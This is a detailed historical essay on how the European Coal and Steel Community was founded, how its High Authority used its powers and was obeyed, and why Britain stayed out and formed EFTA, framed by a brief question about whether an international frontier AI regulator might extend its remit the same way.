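# How the European Coal and Steel Community led to the European Union, and whether a frontier AI body could spread its authority the same way

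## What was the European Coal and Steel Community, and why did six governments accept it?

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) was an international organisation that governed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The six governments signed its founding treaty, the Treaty of Paris, on 18 April 1951. The treaty took effect in July 1952 and ran for fifty years. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who took no orders from any government, and its decisions on coal and steel bound both firms and governments. In 1957 the same six countries founded two more communities, and today's European Union grew out of the three.

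That sequence has made the ECSC the standard example of the idea that governments which hand over authority in one narrow field will eventually hand over more. The idea matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because an international body that began by regulating those models might come to govern much else. How far the ECSC supports the idea depends partly on why governments created the Community, and their reasons had a lot to do with the state of coal, steel and Germany in 1950.

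### Coal, steel and the Ruhr

Western Europe in 1950 ran on coal. Steel went into the rails, bridges and machinery needed for rebuilding, and also into tanks and guns. A country short of coal or steel would recover slowly, and one with plenty of both could rearm. The biggest concentration of both was in West Germany's Ruhr.

French blast furnaces needed coke, which ovens make from a particular grade of coal, and France looked to the Ruhr for that coal. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) explains in a note that German sellers could practise dual pricing, charging foreign buyers more than German ones in a shortage, so that German steelmakers paid less for a basic input than their French competitors.

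After the war, the occupying powers capped German steel output at 7.5 million tonnes in 1946 and 11 million from 1947, and an International Authority for the Ruhr shared out the region's coal, coke and steel between Germany and its neighbours. But by 1949, according to the political scientists Alter and Steinberg (2007) in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, the United States clearly planned a sovereign Germany largely free of outside control, and the French proposal was an attempt to keep German industry from falling under German control alone.

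At the start of 1950 France lacked coal, but steel was expected to be in surplus, so Alter and Steinberg's description of a general fear of scarcity in both needs qualifying for steel. The French politician André Philip (1951), in *European Coal and Steel Community*, a report to the Assembly of the Council of Europe, recalled that the experts in Geneva expected too little demand for steel and that steelmakers were joining together to revive their pre-war cartel. Rearmament turned the expected glut into a shortage within a year. Philip noticed that steel firms which had been ready to tolerate the plan in 1950 began to find fault with it once the orders came in.

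### The Schuman Declaration

On 3 May 1950 Jean Monnet, who ran the French government's economic planning office, finished a paper for ministers. In it, available in German as *Memorandum von Jean Monnet*, Monnet (1950) predicted what would happen in the coming weeks if France did nothing. Germany was asking to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes. France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give way. Cheap German exports would follow, French firms would demand protection, the old cartels would return, and French industry would retreat behind its tariffs. But Monnet reasoned that the Americans had no better idea of their own and would accept a constructive alternative, especially one from France. He wanted a single action on a limited but decisive point that would change the terms of every other problem.

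Robert Schuman, the foreign minister, announced that action on 9 May. His declaration, on the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* page, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Independent people would run the Authority, and their decisions would be enforceable in every member country. Customs duties on coal and steel would end at once, and a fund would help firms adjust. Schuman argued that joint production would make war between member countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He also called the scheme a first step in the federation of Europe.

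Hardly anyone had expected the Schuman Plan. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950), Acheson, the American secretary of state, passed on to Washington what the embassy in Paris had learned. He reported that Monnet had spoken to only a few ministers, that the cabinet had approved the plan after a very short discussion, and that nobody had consulted the steel industry.

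Monnet's own aims were partly industrial. His group and French finance officials admitted to the Americans that the steel industry of Lorraine, in eastern France, would tend to dominate once France and Germany competed on equal terms. One of his deputies thought that perhaps a fifth of French coal capacity would have to close in exchange. From the beginning, the group also called the merger a "threshold". They expected it to quickly force further steps, such as lower trade barriers and more uniform domestic policies, but conceded that they had not thought those steps through.

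Schuman's motives were more personal. He was born and grew up in Luxembourg, but he was a German citizen at birth because his father came from the part of Lorraine that Germany had annexed from France in 1871. He became French only when the territory returned to France after the First World War. In *Europe Recast*, the historian Dinan (2014) describes reconciliation between the two countries as his first concern. His career was also at stake. Pierre Uri, one of Monnet's collaborators, recalled decades later that Schuman's aide Bernard Clappier had seen that the government was about to fall and that the plan would either ruin Schuman or save him.

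Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, wanted standing for his country. In his *Official reply by Konrad Adenauer to Robert Schuman* (1950), dated the day before the plan was announced, he agreed to help work it out without having seen its details. In his *Personal reply by Konrad Adenauer to Robert Schuman* (1950), he wrote that Germans would welcome the plan because France and Germany would work on a common task "with equal rights" for the first time since 1945.

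The Americans were pleased but wary. On 10 May Acheson (1950), in *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, recognised that the scheme involved a real transfer of sovereignty. But he advised against approving it so soon, because it might turn out to be a cartel and because France had tried before to get control of the Ruhr's mines and steelworks.

Historians still disagree about how much idealism lay behind the Schuman Plan. Dinan recounts the economic historian Alan Milward's argument, based on government archives, that French officials had been looking for a way to live with German recovery since early 1948, under constant American pressure, and that this led to the plan. Monnet's memorandum supports much of this argument, but it opens with the Cold War and the danger of actual war, and doesn't discuss steel tonnages until its third part.

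### What each government got

Talks began in Paris on 20 June 1950 with Monnet in the chair. Schuman required governments to accept a supranational High Authority before they could join, which kept Britain away. Monnet hoped for a treaty by the end of the month, according to a French diplomat's memoirs, but it took until the following spring.

France wanted to buy German coal on the same terms as German firms, and on paper it succeeded. The negotiators banned discrimination between buyers, which ruled out dual pricing among the six, and agreed to end special freight rates at frontiers. French mines, many of which had higher costs than those in the Ruhr, received some protection during the transition period. Philip reported that their output would not have to fall by more than a million tons a year, about 1.75 per cent.

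Germany gained equality. The High Authority would gradually take over the functions of the Ruhr Authority, which would then cease to exist. The British Foreign Office (1951) recommended that Britain agree to this, and to ending the controls on German steel production and capacity, as soon as practicable after the treaty took effect. In any future shortage, German and French mines would be subject to the same rationing rules.

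In return, Bonn had to accept the end of the single agency that sold Ruhr coal and limits on the Ruhr's industrial combines, whose steel companies would have to sell collieries they owned. This was the hardest part of the talks, and Monnet could not win it alone, so he turned to John J. McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* concludes from this episode that the ECSC was essentially a bargain between West Germany and the United States. That conclusion is persuasive on the cartels but explains much less about the concessions to the other four members, which came out of ordinary haggling.

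Belgium had the most exposed coal industry. Philip explained that for five years the High Authority would collect a levy from coal producers in countries with below-average costs, starting at 1.5 per cent of their receipts and shrinking by a fifth each year, to support the high-cost producers. Belgian output would not have to fall by more than 3 per cent a year, and the Belgian government could keep its coal market separate from the common one until the transition ended. Italy worried about its steel firms, which were among the least competitive in Europe. Alter and Steinberg record that it won the right to keep protecting them for five years.

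The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg (together, Benelux) charged duties of only 1 to 6 per cent on foreign steel, against 10 to 30 per cent in the three larger countries, so a common tariff threatened to make their imports more expensive. They kept their low rates on a quantity of steel equal to their existing imports. The main Dutch demand, though, was political. Monnet wanted a highly independent planning body, and the Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it. According to the CVCE archive's *Negotiations on the ECSC Treaty*, all three Benelux delegations had similar worries and asked for precisely defined powers and a fixed time limit on them.

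Europeana's online exhibition *The Schuman plan* gives almost the opposite account, in which the Benelux countries feared Franco-German domination and therefore called for a genuinely independent High Authority. The two accounts are compatible, because a small country might well want an executive that France and West Germany could not steer and that could not interfere too much at home. Luxembourg, the smallest of the six, got a minister in the Council, four of the 78 seats in the Assembly and, from 1952, the High Authority's offices.

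The treaty was awkward to defend at home because opponents in each country were sure that the other side had won. German critics called it a capitulation that handed the Ruhr to France. French critics predicted an invasion of German metal goods and the closure of French mines. Philip said each side believed that its own wages and costs were higher than its neighbour's. He thought the real differences were much smaller, but admitted that nobody could prove it until the High Authority had collected figures on costs. The governments signed without knowing exactly who would gain.

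### Supranational and intergovernmental

The treaty, available as CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), set up four institutions:

- The High Authority was the executive, with nine members who served six-year terms and could include no more than two nationals of any one country.
- The Council consisted of one minister from each government, and the High Authority needed its consent for certain decisions.
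- The Common Assembly brought together 78 delegates, whom the national parliaments could choose from among their own members, and it could force the whole High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote.
- The Court of Justice had seven judges, to whom firms and governments could appeal against the High Authority.

A body is supranational if it can take binding decisions without the agreement of every member government. It is intergovernmental if governments decide together and each keeps a veto. Suppose five of the nine members of the High Authority voted to order French steelmakers to stop undercutting their published prices. The order would stand even if both French members had voted against it and the French government objected, unless the Court struck it down.

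By contrast, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which Western European states had founded in 1948 to manage American aid, needed each government to agree. Its members had freed 60 per cent of their trade from restrictions, and some had freed 75 per cent, but Philip was certain they would get no further that way. Monnet likewise complained that bringing sovereign states together in a council did not produce unity.

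The ECSC was not purely supranational, since the Council gave governments a role in its decisions. Accounts differ on how strong a check the Council was. Philip assured his colleagues that it had no supervisory rights over the High Authority, but he was campaigning for ratification, and his own report shows that production quotas required the Council's assent. René Massigli, the French ambassador in London, remarked that the dreaded word "supranational" appeared only in Article 9 of the treaty, where it meant no more than that the members were independent of the governments that had appointed them. He was right about the word, but the High Authority's power came from Articles 13 and 14, under which it voted by majority and its decisions were binding in every detail.

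### Dates

- 1950: Schuman announces the plan on 9 May, and six governments open talks on 20 June.
- 1951: The six sign the Treaty of Paris on 18 April. It takes effect the next year.
- 1957: On 25 March, in Rome, the same six sign the treaties founding the European Economic Community (EEC), a general common market, and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom).
- 1967: The three communities begin to share one Council and one executive, the Commission, which absorbs the High Authority.
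- 1986: The member states, by now twelve, sign the Single European Act, which commits them to complete a single market by 1992.
- 1992: The twelve sign the Maastricht Treaty, which creates the European Union.
- 2002: The Treaty of Paris expires, and the ECSC ends with it.

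## What could the High Authority order, and was it obeyed?

Under the treaty, the High Authority could tax coal and steel firms, inspect their records, fine them and break up their mergers. Between 1952 and 1958 it used these powers cautiously, and firms and governments got round many of its rules. Some of this was outright disobedience, but some resulted from the powers the treaty had left to national governments.

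### The powers in the treaty

Besides binding decisions, the High Authority could issue recommendations and opinions under Article 14. A recommendation set a binding objective but let the recipient choose the means, and an opinion was not binding.

On some subjects the High Authority only had to consult the Council of Ministers, and could then do as it liked. On others it needed the Council's "concurrence", which normally meant the votes of four of the six ministers, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the ministers split three against three and the High Authority stood by its proposal after a second reading, the proposal passed if two such countries were among the three in favour. So West Germany and France, the biggest producers, needed only one ally to pass one of its proposals.

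The main powers in the treaty text at CVCE were these:

| Article | What the High Authority could do | Did the Council have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Collect a levy on coal and steel output | No, up to 1 per cent of average value; above that, by two-thirds |
| 54 | Lend to firms, demand their investment plans in advance and give opinions on them | No, except for loans to certain related works, which needed unanimity |
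| 58 | Set production quotas in a "manifest crisis" of falling demand | Yes |
| 59 | Ration coal and steel in a serious shortage | The Council set the shares by unanimity; if it could not, the High Authority did so alone |
| 60 | Make firms publish their prices and define unfair pricing | No, only consultation |
| 61 | Fix maximum or minimum prices | No, only consultation |
| 65 | Strike down cartels and authorise some joint selling | No |
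| 66 | Approve or refuse mergers and undo illegal ones | Not for single mergers; yes for the rule exempting small ones |
| 88 | Find a state in breach and impose sanctions | Not for the finding; by two-thirds for the sanctions |
| 95 | Act where the treaty had made no provision | Yes, unanimously |

The High Authority's nine members could act on prices, cartels and individual mergers even if every minister on the Council objected. They needed the Council's consent mainly to cut production in a slump, punish a government or do something new. Alter and Steinberg's statement that the Council had to assent formally to the High Authority's policy measures is therefore too broad.

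If the Council of Ministers deadlocked during a shortage, Article 59 put the High Authority in charge of rationing, but under Article 58 the High Authority could not impose quotas during a glut without the Council's agreement. The drafters had scarcity in mind, but the crisis that came was a coal glut, and in 1959 the Council refused the quotas.

The High Authority had limited power over investment. It could study a steelmaker's plan for a new mill and publish an unfavourable opinion, but the opinion was binding only if the plan depended on subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty banned. Even then, the firm could go ahead with its own money.

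The High Authority could fine a firm up to twice the value of the sales it made at illegal prices, and up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for taking part in a cartel that restricted production. National authorities had to collect these fines without reopening the case, and only the Court could suspend collection. The High Authority's inspectors had the same rights of entry and inquiry as each country's tax officials.

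Governments faced much weaker penalties, and the High Authority could not fine them. If it thought a state was in breach, it had to hear the state's side, issue a reasoned decision and set a deadline. The state could then appeal to the Court. If the state lost or let the deadline pass, the High Authority could, with the agreement of two-thirds of the Council, withhold money it owed the state or let the other members retaliate in coal and steel trade.

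Article 95 also allowed some changes to the High Authority's powers without a new treaty. After the transition period, the High Authority and five-sixths of the Council could propose changes, which then needed the approval of the Court and a large majority in the Assembly. But the changes could not alter the Community's aims or the balance between its institutions. The High Authority could not extend its own authority to a neighbouring industry such as oil or chemicals without an amendment ratified by all six states.

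### The price lists and the Monnet margin

To catch price discrimination, Article 60 of the treaty required each firm to publish its prices and conditions of sale and stick to them. A firm could charge less than its list price only to match a competitor's lower delivered price.

The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened on 10 February 1953. Two days later the High Authority (1953) issued its rules on price lists for coal and ore, signed by Monnet, its first president. Steel followed in May. A new list could not take effect until five days after the High Authority received it.

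The trouble on this point came mainly from steel, and *Opinion of Mr Lagrange* (Lagrange, 1954) explains why. Maurice Lagrange was the Court's advocate general, who gave the judges an independent opinion before they ruled. In his account, the steelmakers of each country had clearly agreed on their prices before publishing them, and had set some too high. Demand was weak, and the prices firms charged soon fell well below the lists. The firms should have published lower prices, but they gave discounts instead, probably because they feared an open cut would speed up the fall. Customers who got a discount had no reason to report it.

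The High Authority could have fined the firms or used Article 65 to attack the agreements behind the lists. For eight months it did neither. Lagrange thought the High Authority might well have been right to hold back, since the suspected agreement probably covered every steel firm in the Community and prosecution would have been "a sort of declaration of war on producers" just after the market had opened. A member of the High Authority said enforcing the lists would have turned it into the "cartel police", because it would have been holding firms to prices they had fixed together.

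On 7 January 1954 the High Authority changed the rules instead. A firm now had to publish a new price list only if its average price over the previous 60 days differed from its list price by more than 2.5 per cent. For example, a mill that listed steel beams at 100 francs and sold half at 99 and half at 97 would average 98 and could keep its old list. If it sold them all at 96, it would have to publish a new one. Firms still had to give comparable buyers the same terms, and they had to report their average, largest and smallest deviations to the High Authority twice a month.

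This tolerance became known as the Monnet margin. Lagrange reported that most firms seem to have given the full 2.5 per cent as a discount for about three months. He thought the price lists in force when the new system began were very likely still too high, although the new rules required published prices to match real ones on the day of publication.

The French and Italian governments and two Italian steel associations asked the Court to annul the change. France argued that competitors could not match prices they could not see, and that nobody could prove discrimination if prices could change constantly. The High Authority replied that Article 60 required firms to publish prices "to the extent" that the Authority prescribed, so it could decide how much publication was useful. Lagrange found the wording inconclusive, so he relied on the treaty's general aim of normal competition and advised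 the judges to dismiss the case.

The Court rejected his advice. In its first judgment, *France v ECSC High Authority*, on 21 December 1954, it held that firms must publish exact prices before any sale, without exception. It read the words "to the extent" as letting the High Authority settle only the details of publication. In the parallel Italian case, the Court of Justice (1954) annulled the article that contained the margin but upheld the other two decisions of 7 January, including the duty to report deviations. The High Authority therefore lost its first case for being too lenient with industry, on complaints from two of the governments it was supposed to supervise.

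Alter and Steinberg report two opposite readings of the episode. William Diebold, an American economist who published a long study of the Community in 1959, saw the margin as a sign that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. Ernst Haas, the political scientist whose 1958 book on the ECSC founded the main theory of how integration spreads, thought it showed flexibility. Diebold's reading is more convincing, because the High Authority admitted in a 1954 report that breaches of the price rules were more common than compliance, and it changed the rule only after failing to enforce it.

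Haas's view has some support, though. By November 1954, according to Lagrange, firms were amending their lists fairly often, and a few had recently filed new ones without agreeing them with competitors. But demand had picked up by then, and a mill that wanted to charge more than its list price had to issue a new list first, so sellers had their own reason to publish. Firms followed the rule when it suited them, but ignored it in a slump because it would have forced them to advertise price cuts.

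### Cartels and mergers

The High Authority was slow to enforce the ban on cartels. Carret (2023), in *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition*, describes the biggest case, the sale of Ruhr coal, which made up almost half of the Community's output. Five days before the common market in coal opened, the Ruhr mines reorganised their sales into six "independent joint selling agencies" under one controlling body. The High Authority saw that this left no effective competition, and it capped prices until 1956. It then authorised three agencies to replace the single organisation. In the autumn of 1957 all three raised their prices at the same time.

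The Court later backed the High Authority when it refused to let the three agencies merge. But coal was losing markets to other fuels, and the High Authority accepted two agencies in 1963. In 1969 the Commission, its successor, approved a single agency.

The High Authority was even more lenient with mergers. *The Difficult Path to an Economic Rule of Law* (Warlouzet and Witschke, 2012) notes that the detailed rules came into force only in the summer of 1954, after French steelmakers had bought a Ruhr mining company. By 1958 the High Authority had dealt with 104 cases, 46 of them German, and had prohibited none, according to the historian Wolfram Kaiser in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration*. This may have complied with the treaty, because Article 66 required the High Authority to approve a merger that would not give the firms power over prices or let them escape competition.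 Still, the lack of refusals in an industry with such a long history of cartels suggests that the test was not demanding.

Kaiser's explanation is that national governments and industry associations largely controlled the hiring of experts for the department that dealt with markets. Its director for steel, Tony Rollman, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in the 1930s, and its director for coal, Hermann Dehnen, had worked for the German coal cartel from 1933 to 1945. When steelmakers formed a new cartel in 1953 to fix prices for exports outside the Community, Monnet concluded that the treaty did not seem to forbid it. This was a reasonable reading, since Article 65 covers competition "within the common market".

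The High Authority was sometimes firmer. In July 1955 it ordered the break-up of an organisation through which 97 per cent of German steel producers bought their scrap. But the High Authority ran its own scrap scheme, so it had more reason than usual to object.

### How governments got round the rules

Governments wanted jobs and growth at home, and none of the three large members left its steel industry to the common market. Alter and Steinberg describe what each of them did:

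- France gave its firms cheap loans with state guarantees, arranged mergers among them and went on controlling domestic steel prices, in violation of the treaty.
- West Germany relied on tax credits, easy credit and relaxed regulation, and dragged its feet over breaking up its large firms until the effort ended in 1958.
- Italy used public investment, tariffs and subsidised scrap, and its exceptions to the rules outlasted their five-year limit. Its steel output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961.

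French price control was a clear breach, but low-interest loans are harder to classify. Article 4 banned subsidies "in any form whatsoever", yet Alter and Steinberg point out that the ECSC was badly equipped to deal with such loans, exchange rates and national regulation, which distorted the market most. They also think governments left the rules unenforced because they had little interest in cross-border competition.

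Governments did reduce or end some national measures. France subsidized coal delivered to plants outside its mining areas. Carret records that the High Authority capped the subsidy at 2,500 million francs in 1954, lowered the cap to 1,800 million in 1955 and allowed only 350 million for the last year of the transition period, which ended in February 1958. Governments also kept their promise to end special freight rates at frontiers. Rates on international routes fell, and domestic rates rose slightly.

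Special rail rates for favoured regions and firms lasted longer. When the transition ended, the High Authority told France and West Germany to abolish most of them. The German government sued, as did a French firm and a group of German firms backed by their regional governments. They lost in 1960, and West Germany brought its rates into line.

The dispute over the German miners' bonus lasted even longer. From 1956 the federal government paid underground miners a tax-free bonus, which lowered the mines' costs. The High Authority objected, but in 1957 it accepted a German offer to offset the bonus by making the mines pay more into the miners' pension fund. Dutch coal producers were not satisfied and went to Court twice. In 1961 the judges ruled that the bonus was an illegal subsidy and that an offsetting payment could not make it legal. West Germany repealed it in 1964, after three more years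 of pressure from the High Authority.

Alter and Steinberg write that the High Authority was the only actor truly held to ECSC rules. This fits the first five years fairly well, but the Court of Justice later ruled against governments and firms too. The Court was also not always strict with the High Authority. In *Judgment of the Court, Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique/High Authority* (1956), it accepted that the High Authority had some independence in choosing how to carry out the treaty.

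### Counting the cases

The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases from 1953 to 1963, but an average of 5.5 a year from 1964 to 1969. Alter and Steinberg, who give these figures, suggest that the number fell because the High Authority was no longer making much policy worth challenging in court.

The first figure makes the 1950s look busier than they were. Cases averaged 31 a year from 1958 to 1963, which leaves only about 40 for the first five years combined. They surged when the transition period ended. Until then, the High Authority had often used transitional provisions to excuse subsidies and special arrangements. Once those provisions lapsed, it had to act against measures it had tolerated, and the governments and firms that benefited went to Court. The count also exaggerates the number of separate disputes, since eighteen of the cases were German firms' complaints about the same rail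 rates.

The caseload probably fell because the High Authority was giving fewer orders, not because everyone had begun to obey. By then the large states had refused its plan for the coal crisis, and they went on to reject most of its proposals for steel.

### Did it change the coal and steel economy?

In June 1958 Charles de Gaulle, who had just returned to power in France, told a meeting of ministers that the ECSC had brought no deep change and had mattered only in secondary fields. Warlouzet and Witschke quote the remark from French archives. Haas, writing at about the same time, was more impressed. He saw that member countries were getting a growing share of their coal and steel from one another, and took this as evidence that a common market existed.

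Diebold, who looked at much the same years, found little sign that the ECSC itself had changed the pattern of production or trade. The historian John Gillingham agreed in 1991, calling the economic impact "slight".

Haas and Diebold could both be right, because trade among the six might have grown without the ECSC. Western Europe was rebuilding, and its industries would buy steel wherever they could find it. According to Alter and Steinberg, no tariffs or quotas on coal, iron ore or scrap were in effect when the common market opened, so abolishing them changed nothing. France's main economic worry, access to German coking coal, faded as cheap American coal arrived.

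In *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*, the economic historian Eline Poelmans describes forces that would have affected these industries even without the High Authority. Member countries exported only a small part of their coal. Imported ore and coal became cheaper, and new steelworks moved to the coast. The old industrial region around the Ruhr, Lorraine and Belgium made 91 per cent of the six countries' steel in 1952 and 73 per cent in 1967. The High Authority deserves little of the credit or blame for these changes.

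Separating the two views would require comparing the trade that happened with the trade that would have happened anyway. One could try this because the common market opened in stages, for coal in February 1953, for ordinary steel in May 1953 and for special steels in August 1954, while Italy kept its steel tariffs for several more years. If the common market mattered, trade in each product should have jumped after its own opening date, and trade with Italy should have lagged. Coal and steel trade among the six countries should also have grown more than their steel trade with outsiders, and more than their trade with each other in goods that the ECSC did not cover, such as machinery or chemicals. Price differences between neighbouring countries should have narrowed. If trade in all these goods rose together, Diebold's reading would fit the evidence better.

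A slump would be a harder test, because a firm that buys foreign steel only when its usual supplier has run out will stop buying it when demand falls. Haas would need to show that cross-border sales survived the recession of 1958 and 1959.

Without such a comparison, the case for a large effect is weak. The rail rates and the French coal subsidy show that the High Authority could change particular prices, but it left steel prices mostly free and let firms and governments largely shape the industry's structure. Gillingham, who rated the economic effect low, still credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent. If the Plan also led to the EEC, the High Authority's success in running coal and steel is unlikely to be the reason.

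## Why did Britain refuse to join, and what came of its rival free trade club?

The High Authority never governed Britain, the largest coal and steel producer in Western Europe. In June 1950 Stafford Cripps, the British finance minister, told the House of Commons that Britain mined about half of Western Europe's coal and made about a third of its steel, according to *Schuman Plan*, Hansard's official record of the debate. The six founding members therefore started their pool with at most half of the region's coal and two-thirds of its steel. Britain joined the European Communities in 1973, but the coal and steel body had little to do with it.

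### The French condition

On 25 May 1950 the French government sent London a draft announcement, reproduced in CVCE's *Memorandum from the French Government to the British Government* (2013). In it the participating governments declared that they were resolved to pool their coal and steel and to set up an authority whose decisions would bind them. Governments had to accept this principle before negotiating the details, as Adenauer already had. Cripps later conceded that British ministers might have destroyed the agreement between France and Germany if they had come to the talks asking whether there should be a supranational authority at all.

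Britain offered to take part without any commitment. France refused but softened the wording, making the pool and the authority an "immediate aim". It wanted an answer by 8 p.m. on 2 June.

The Cabinet met that afternoon without the prime minister, Clement Attlee, or Cripps. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, was in hospital, where two ministers had visited him that morning. According to CVCE's *Record of a conversation with Ernest Bevin on the Schuman Plan* (2012), he regarded the French terms as an ultimatum and thought giving in would encourage France to try the same thing again. But he wanted the plan to succeed and was willing to let France go ahead without Britain. The Cabinet agreed to suggest a meeting of ministers instead, which France rejected.

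Ministers complained that they had been given 24 hours to answer. That was true of the final draft, but they had known the main condition for at least a week, and their officials thought the new wording was basically the same as the old. A longer deadline would probably not have changed their answer.

### Why the Cabinet said no

According to the minutes in CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (2012), ministers refused mainly because they felt that no British government could accept the principle before it knew how the scheme would affect key industries, exports and jobs.

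Coal was especially sensitive because the state had owned the mines since 1947. On 13 June, a Labour MP asked Attlee who would employ the National Coal Board's three-quarters of a million miners under the plan, and Attlee replied that he couldn't say because France had supplied no details (Hansard, 1950). Parliament had also voted in 1949 to nationalise steel, but the Conservatives were still fighting the decision, and the state did not take over the companies until 1951.

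The French proposal would not have changed who owned the industries. Cripps was worried about control, and feared that the new authority could put a whole coalfield or steel town out of work without answering to anyone for the consequences. In June 1950 nobody could have known that the treaty the six eventually signed would give the High Authority no such power.

Ministers also said that Britain should be slow to give up any sovereignty without consulting the Commonwealth, the association of Britain and countries it had formerly ruled, whose members gave one another's goods preferential access. The Commonwealth was a serious interest, but it probably did not decide the matter in June. Attlee admitted that he thought there had been no time to consult it before replying. Winston Churchill, the Conservative leader, said on the second day of the debate (Hansard, *Schuman Plan*) that asking for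 time to do so would have been the best argument the government could have used.

Britain's relationship with the United States gave it reasons both to join and to refuse. In CVCE's *Report by Committee of Officials* (2012), civil servants advised the Cabinet that the economic arguments were "not conclusive one way or the other" and that the main issues were political. Britain's settled policy was to make no irrevocable commitment to Europe, and the Atlantic allies had just decided to strengthen their own alliance. But the American government liked the Schuman Plan, and the Cabinet worried that Americans would see a refusal as more British stalling.

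The government's underlying objection was to binding authority itself. Cripps thought that cooperation between governments was working well. British trade with the other members of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) had grown from £600 million in 1947 to £974 million in 1949. He doubted that a supranational body could work in democracies unless they first formed a complete political federation. His party had also just published a pamphlet arguing that full economic integration required common socialist planning policies. Attlee said the pamphlet was not government policy, but the Conservatives suspected that he would have been more flexible with socialist governments.

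Anthony Eden, for the Conservatives, wanted Britain to go to Paris on the same terms as the Dutch, who had reserved the right to withdraw. Cripps answered that the Dutch had accepted the principle and could back out only if it proved unworkable. He added that a British walkout would do far more damage, since the Dutch produced only 1/40 of the coal and 1/150 of the steel.

Churchill replied that Parliament would have to ratify any treaty, so Britain could attend the talks and still say no. This was a good argument for attending, but Churchill did not want full membership of a European federation either. Duncan Sandys, a minister in the later Conservative government, told MPs in 1955 that both parties had always agreed that Britain could not fully join a supranational organisation of this kind (Hansard, 1955). The parties had disagreed mostly about tactics.

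### Association without commitment

By mid-July 1950, according to Milward, British ministers and officials had settled on association with whatever the six created. In December 1953 Monnet, as president of the High Authority, proposed a more substantial arrangement, in which Britain and the Community would reduce or abolish protection between their coal and steel markets and follow some common rules. The Conservative government decided it was too early for that.

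The two sides signed a much weaker agreement on 21 December 1954. It set up a Council of Association with up to four members from each side (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement concerning the relations between the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1956). The two sides would exchange information, examine tariffs and other barriers, and consult each other before restricting trade in a slump or a shortage, after which each could do as it liked. The six governments were wary too. Under a separate protocol, the High Authority could draw up tariff proposals with Britain during the transition period only if all six ministers told it to.

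In 1960 a Foreign Office minister said that Britain's association with the ECSC was useful for discussion, and that Britain would consider joining only as part of a wider European settlement (Hansard, 1960). So after seven years, the common market in coal and steel was not enough on its own to bring Britain in.

### A free trade area for seventeen countries

In 1955 the six began planning a general common market, and Britain soon withdrew from the talks. It proposed instead a free trade area in industrial goods for all seventeen members of the OEEC.

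Members of a free trade area or a common market abolish tariffs and quotas on one another's goods. In a free trade area, each country keeps its own tariff on goods from outside, while members of a common market charge a single external tariff, adopt common rules, and let workers and capital move freely.

The difference matters because goods can take a detour. Before the ECSC, steel duties were much lower in the Benelux countries than in France. Suppose the Dutch duty is 5 per cent and the French duty 20 per cent, and American steel costs $100 a tonne before duty:

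| Arrangement | Cost if landed in France | Cost if landed in Rotterdam and sent on to France |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade area, no check on origin | $120 | $105 |
| Free trade area, with certificates of origin | $120 | $125 |
| Common market with a 12 per cent tariff | $112 | $112 |

In the first case every importer would use Rotterdam, and the French duty would be useless. With a certificate of origin, French customs would see that the steel was American and charge the full 20 per cent, on top of the $5 already paid to the Dutch. Even if the Dutch refunded the $5, the detour would save nothing. With a common tariff, nobody needs to check where the goods were made.

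Certificates of origin do not offset differences in tariffs on materials, however. Suppose a British firm buys Canadian metal duty-free for $60, spends $40 turning it into a machine and sells the machine in France for $100. A French rival that pays 10 per cent duty on the same metal has costs of $106. The British machine would normally get a certificate because it was made in Britain. A common tariff would remove the British firm's advantage, but Britain would have to tax Canadian metal and risk losing the preferences that Canada gave British exports in return.

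Reginald Maudling, the British minister who chaired the talks from October 1957, described them in Hansard's *European Free Trade Area*. He thought certificates and a code of good conduct would deal with the tariff problem. The OEEC's staff listed external tariffs, the harmonisation of economic and social policies, and institutions as the unsettled questions. Progress was slow, partly because the six had to agree on a common position and then found it hard to change.

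In early summer 1958 Maudling considered declaring a deadlock, but colleagues from both camps asked him to carry on. In July the committee agreed on principles for certificates of origin. In October the six confirmed in writing that they wanted a free trade area to begin on 1 January 1959.

On 14 November Jacques Soustelle, the French information minister, told the press that the free trade area Britain wanted was impossible without a common external tariff and harmonised economic and social policies. The US Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* adds that France had apparently not warned the other governments. Maudling postponed the next meeting, and the talks never recovered.

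He believed the talks had failed because the will to agree had gone, and that he had been entitled to trust the assurances he received. But he had also told MPs that France had stated reservations from the start (Hansard, 1958). Warlouzet (2011), in *De Gaulle as a Father of Europe*, argues that the project could easily have succeeded. In his view, France would have had to accept it if the EEC had not existed, and the EEC would probably have dissolved into it if de Gaulle had not come to power in 1958. France had objected before de Gaulle returned, but an earlier, weaker government might have had to drop its objections.

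### The European Free Trade Association and the two vetoes

On 1 January 1959 the six cut the tariffs on one another's goods by a tenth, which put other countries' exporters at a disadvantage. Britain, Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland responded by founding the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) in 1960. They abolished tariffs on most industrial goods among themselves by the end of 1966. Each member kept its own external tariffs, so they relied on certificates of origin to show which goods qualified, and they created no supranational executive.

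EFTA's record suggests that Maudling was right about certificates, at least in practice. But Britain's six partners had fewer people combined than Britain did, so EFTA could not replace the market Britain had failed to reach.

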